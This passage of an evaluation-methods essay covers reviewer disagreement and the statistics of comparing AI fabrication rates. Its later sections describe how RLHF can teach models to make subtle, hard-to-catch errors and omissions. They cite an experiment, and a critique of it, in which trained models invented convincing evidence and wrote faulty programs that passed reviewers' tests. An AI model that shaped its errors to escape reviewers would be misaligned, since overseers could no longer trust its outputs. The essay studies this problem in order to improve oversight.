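Evaluators of medical summaries could combine these ideas by changing only the model's incentive. They could request many summaries of the same record for the same reader, and add to half the requests that the hospital is trying to reduce its number of outstanding follow-up scans. If the nodule appeared much less often in that half, a lack of information or space would not explain the difference well. The physicians would not have to agree on how important the nodule was, because its importance would be the same in both halves.

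### How far experts agree in other evaluations

Disagreement is just as common in prominent evaluations that don't involve summaries. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of AI answers to health questions, physicians decide whether an answer meets a written criterion. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, OpenAI reported 55% to 75% agreement between physicians.

That seems too low, since the two researchers counted disagreements in 22.5% of cases, which implies 77.5% agreement. The difference probably comes from how OpenAI measured agreement. Physicians judged that the answer met the criterion 77% of the time, so they would often agree by chance. If every case had two reviewers, as 94% did, κ, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.36. On the same assumption, a second physician would have agreed with 51% of the first's decisions that an answer failed a criterion and 85% of the decisions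 that it passed. The average is 68%, which is within OpenAI's range.

OpenAI's automated grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.71 on the same kind of average, so it matched physicians about as well as they matched each other. But that level of agreement is a low standard for finding faults.

Agreement was even lower on a task with no written criteria. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. They chose this task because progress in safety research is often hard to verify. They say detecting deception is also hard to verify, because it requires attributing beliefs and intentions to a model.

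Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. In the final test, models had to pick which proposal in each of 92 pairs a researcher had scored higher. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researcher's preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

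The 77% does not mean that safety researchers usually agree about proposals. It applies only to pairs for which one researcher reported strong confidence after discussion and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Without those filters, agreement was close to a coin toss:

| Preferences compared | Agreement with researchers from the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
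| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

These figures come from Baig and colleagues' full paper and cover proposals written for the same prompt. The last row is based on fewer than 20 pairs. Discussion alone did not make researchers agree more with colleagues outside the conversation, and Zegers and colleagues found the same with Dutch physicians. Among the researchers, discussion increased this agreement only when they were confident afterward.

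The 77% is also an estimate. For many of the 92 pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig's team combined scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

The recorded discussions suggest that much of the disagreement was legitimate. Different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work accounted for 23% of disagreements, and different views of a proposal's importance, practicality and novelty for another 21%. Misreading accounted for 17%. (An AI model sorted the transcripts, so these shares are approximate.)

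Filtering gives an evaluator cleaner labels, but it removes the cases where experts are unsure. An honesty test built this way would contain mostly blatant lies and glaring omissions, and a high score would provide little evidence about subtle ones.

### What it costs to compare two models

Suppose 2% of one model's summaries contain a fabrication and 4% of another's do. With perfect reviewers, an evaluator would need about 1,140 summaries from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The usual formula is:

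n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / (q₁ − q₂)²

Here q₁ and q₂ are the rates at which reviewers flag the two models' summaries. The constant 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance and 0.84 to 80% power.

Now suppose the reviewers have a sensitivity of 0.64 and a specificity of 0.83, the values estimated for Forster's physicians. They will flag these shares of the summaries:

- First model: 0.64 × 0.02 + 0.17 × 0.98 = 17.9%
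- Second model: 0.64 × 0.04 + 0.17 × 0.96 = 18.9%

The second model fabricates twice as often, but its flagged rate is less than one percentage point higher. Nearly all the flags are false alarms, which hide the difference and add noise.

| | Flagged rates | Summaries needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewers | 2.0% and 4.0% | 1,140 |
| Sensitivity 0.64, specificity 0.83 | 17.9% and 18.9% | 26,700 |
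| The same reviewers, with a perfect adjudicator checking every flag | 1.3% and 2.6% | 1,800 |

At ten minutes per summary, the comparison would take 380 hours with perfect reviewers and 8,900 hours with these reviewers. The approach in the last row would avoid most of the extra time by having the reviewers read 3,600 summaries and the adjudicator recheck about 660 of them.

### When one model's errors are harder to notice

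The calculation assumes that reviewers are equally accurate on both models. If they aren't, the worse model can receive fewer flags. With the same false-alarm rate for both, this happens if reviewers catch less than about 40% of the second model's fabrications, instead of 64%.

A difference in false alarms is even more dangerous. Suppose reviewers still catch 64% of both models' fabrications but wrongly flag 16% of the second model's clean summaries, compared with 17% of the first's. They would then flag 17.92% of the second model's summaries and 17.94% of the first's, putting the second model very slightly ahead. Something as trivial as tidier formatting could cause that one-point difference in false alarms.

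Reviewing more summaries would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking. Even when an adjudicator checks every flag, the ranking will reverse if reviewers are less than half as likely to notice the second model's fabrications as the first's.

### Rewarding the errors that reviewers miss

Training can create this kind of difference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings, and training then adjusts the first model to score well. Errors that reviewers notice lower the score, but errors they miss don't, and may even raise it if they make the output look more complete.

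Suppose reviewers catch 90% of obvious fabrications and 10% of subtle ones, and raise no false alarms. Training might change a model like this:

| Share of summaries with | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| An obvious fabrication | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| A subtle fabrication | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| Any fabrication | 6.0% | 6.4% |
| A fabrication that reviewers flag | 3.8% | 1.0% |

The flagged rate falls by about three quarters while the true rate rises slightly. The reviewers are as careful as before, but their overall sensitivity has dropped from 63% to 15% because the errors have changed. Even if subtle fabrications had stayed at 2%, the drop in the flagged rate would have overstated the improvement. All of this can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

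Omissions probably carry the same risk, since reviewers often miss them. A model can avoid being caught in a mistake about a complicated finding by leaving the finding out.

The best-known experiment on this dates from 2024. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then judged whether the outputs were correct, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. After training, the models were hardly more often correct, but people approved their work more often. The researchers also measured how often reviewers accepted a wrong output, using questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

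| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training | Reviewers' sensitivity (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 59% → 35% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 53% → 30% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 70% → 52% |

If reviewers raised no false alarms, these changes would let a trained model make 1.4 to 1.8 times as many errors without attracting more flags. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs often passed the few simple tests that reviewers wrote.

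Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later criticised the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They inspected the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never received the passage. The language model could therefore seldom learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could only favour answers that sounded plausible.

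Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with the full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased while accuracy stagnated. When they cut the passages again, accuracy fell back to roughly chance, but the original pattern did not return, so the newer model or their other changes must explain part of the difference. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human reviews.

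Wen's results are therefore weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. They are stronger evidence that reviewers can be much worse at catching one model's errors than another's, because the criticism is about how the models came to differ, not how people judged them. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions.

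A reward model that isn't given the passage is in the same position as the Melbourne reviewers who scored the accuracy of notes about consultations they hadn't attended. Physicians whose ratings will be used to train a model need the record and enough time to read it.

### When a ranking survives

Noisy reviewers can still rank models correctly. If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models, the expected difference in flagged rates is:

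(sensitivity + specificity − 1) × (difference in true rates)

The multiplier for the reviewers in the example is 0.47, so they shrink the difference by about half but do not change its direction. No reviewers who do better than guessing will change its direction, so evaluators who only want to know which model is better can skip the correction for reviewer error if they have enough summaries.

Rankings are also much more reliable when the difference between models is large. If the true fabrication rates were 2% and 20%, about 375 summaries per model would be enough, and reviewers would have to catch less than 22% of the second model's fabrications to reverse the ranking. With rates of 2% and 4%, a far smaller failure would reverse it.

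*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) tests the honesty of 14 models by measuring how they handle questions they have no way of answering, such as those about events after their training ended. Recalculating the scores from human labels kept the models in roughly the same order, but the errors in parts of the score varied by model family. A wide gap between two models is therefore probably real, but a narrow gap between models from different companies could come from scoring errors.

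Evaluators can check for unequal error directly by taking a random sample of the summaries that reviewers passed, with the same number from each model, and having someone search the records at length for what the reviewers missed. The person searching is not told which model wrote which summary. Planting the same errors in both models' summaries would be a weaker test, because it cannot show whether one model's own errors are harder to notice.

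### Which lessons from chart review carry over

The arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no verdict, whether reviewers are reading charts or chatbot transcripts. The values of 0.64 and 0.83 do not carry over, because they describe physicians judging what caused an injury.

Reviewers' strictness may matter less in some other evaluations. It accounted for 17% of the variation in ratings of the American hospital deaths, but in HealthBench the physician's identity accounted for only 2.4%. HealthBench physicians applied specific criteria, which may have left less room for personal standards, so the lower figure may not hold when evaluators simply ask "was this honest?"

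Chart reviewers agree less about whether an injury was preventable than about whether it occurred, because they have to imagine what would have happened with different care, which the record can't show. Judging whether a model knew its statement was false requires a similar inference, so reviewers will probably agree less about dishonesty than about whether a statement is unsupported. The hand-labelled examples in MASK don't test this prediction, because they show how well an AI judge matched manual labels but not how often two people would independently call the same response a lie.

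The chart-review figures look optimistic for models trained on reviewers' verdicts. Such training repeatedly adjusts a model's outputs towards ones that reviewers don't find fault with, whereas patients' records go through no such process. A sensitivity estimate made before training may be far too high afterwards, so evaluators should measure sensitivity again on the trained model.
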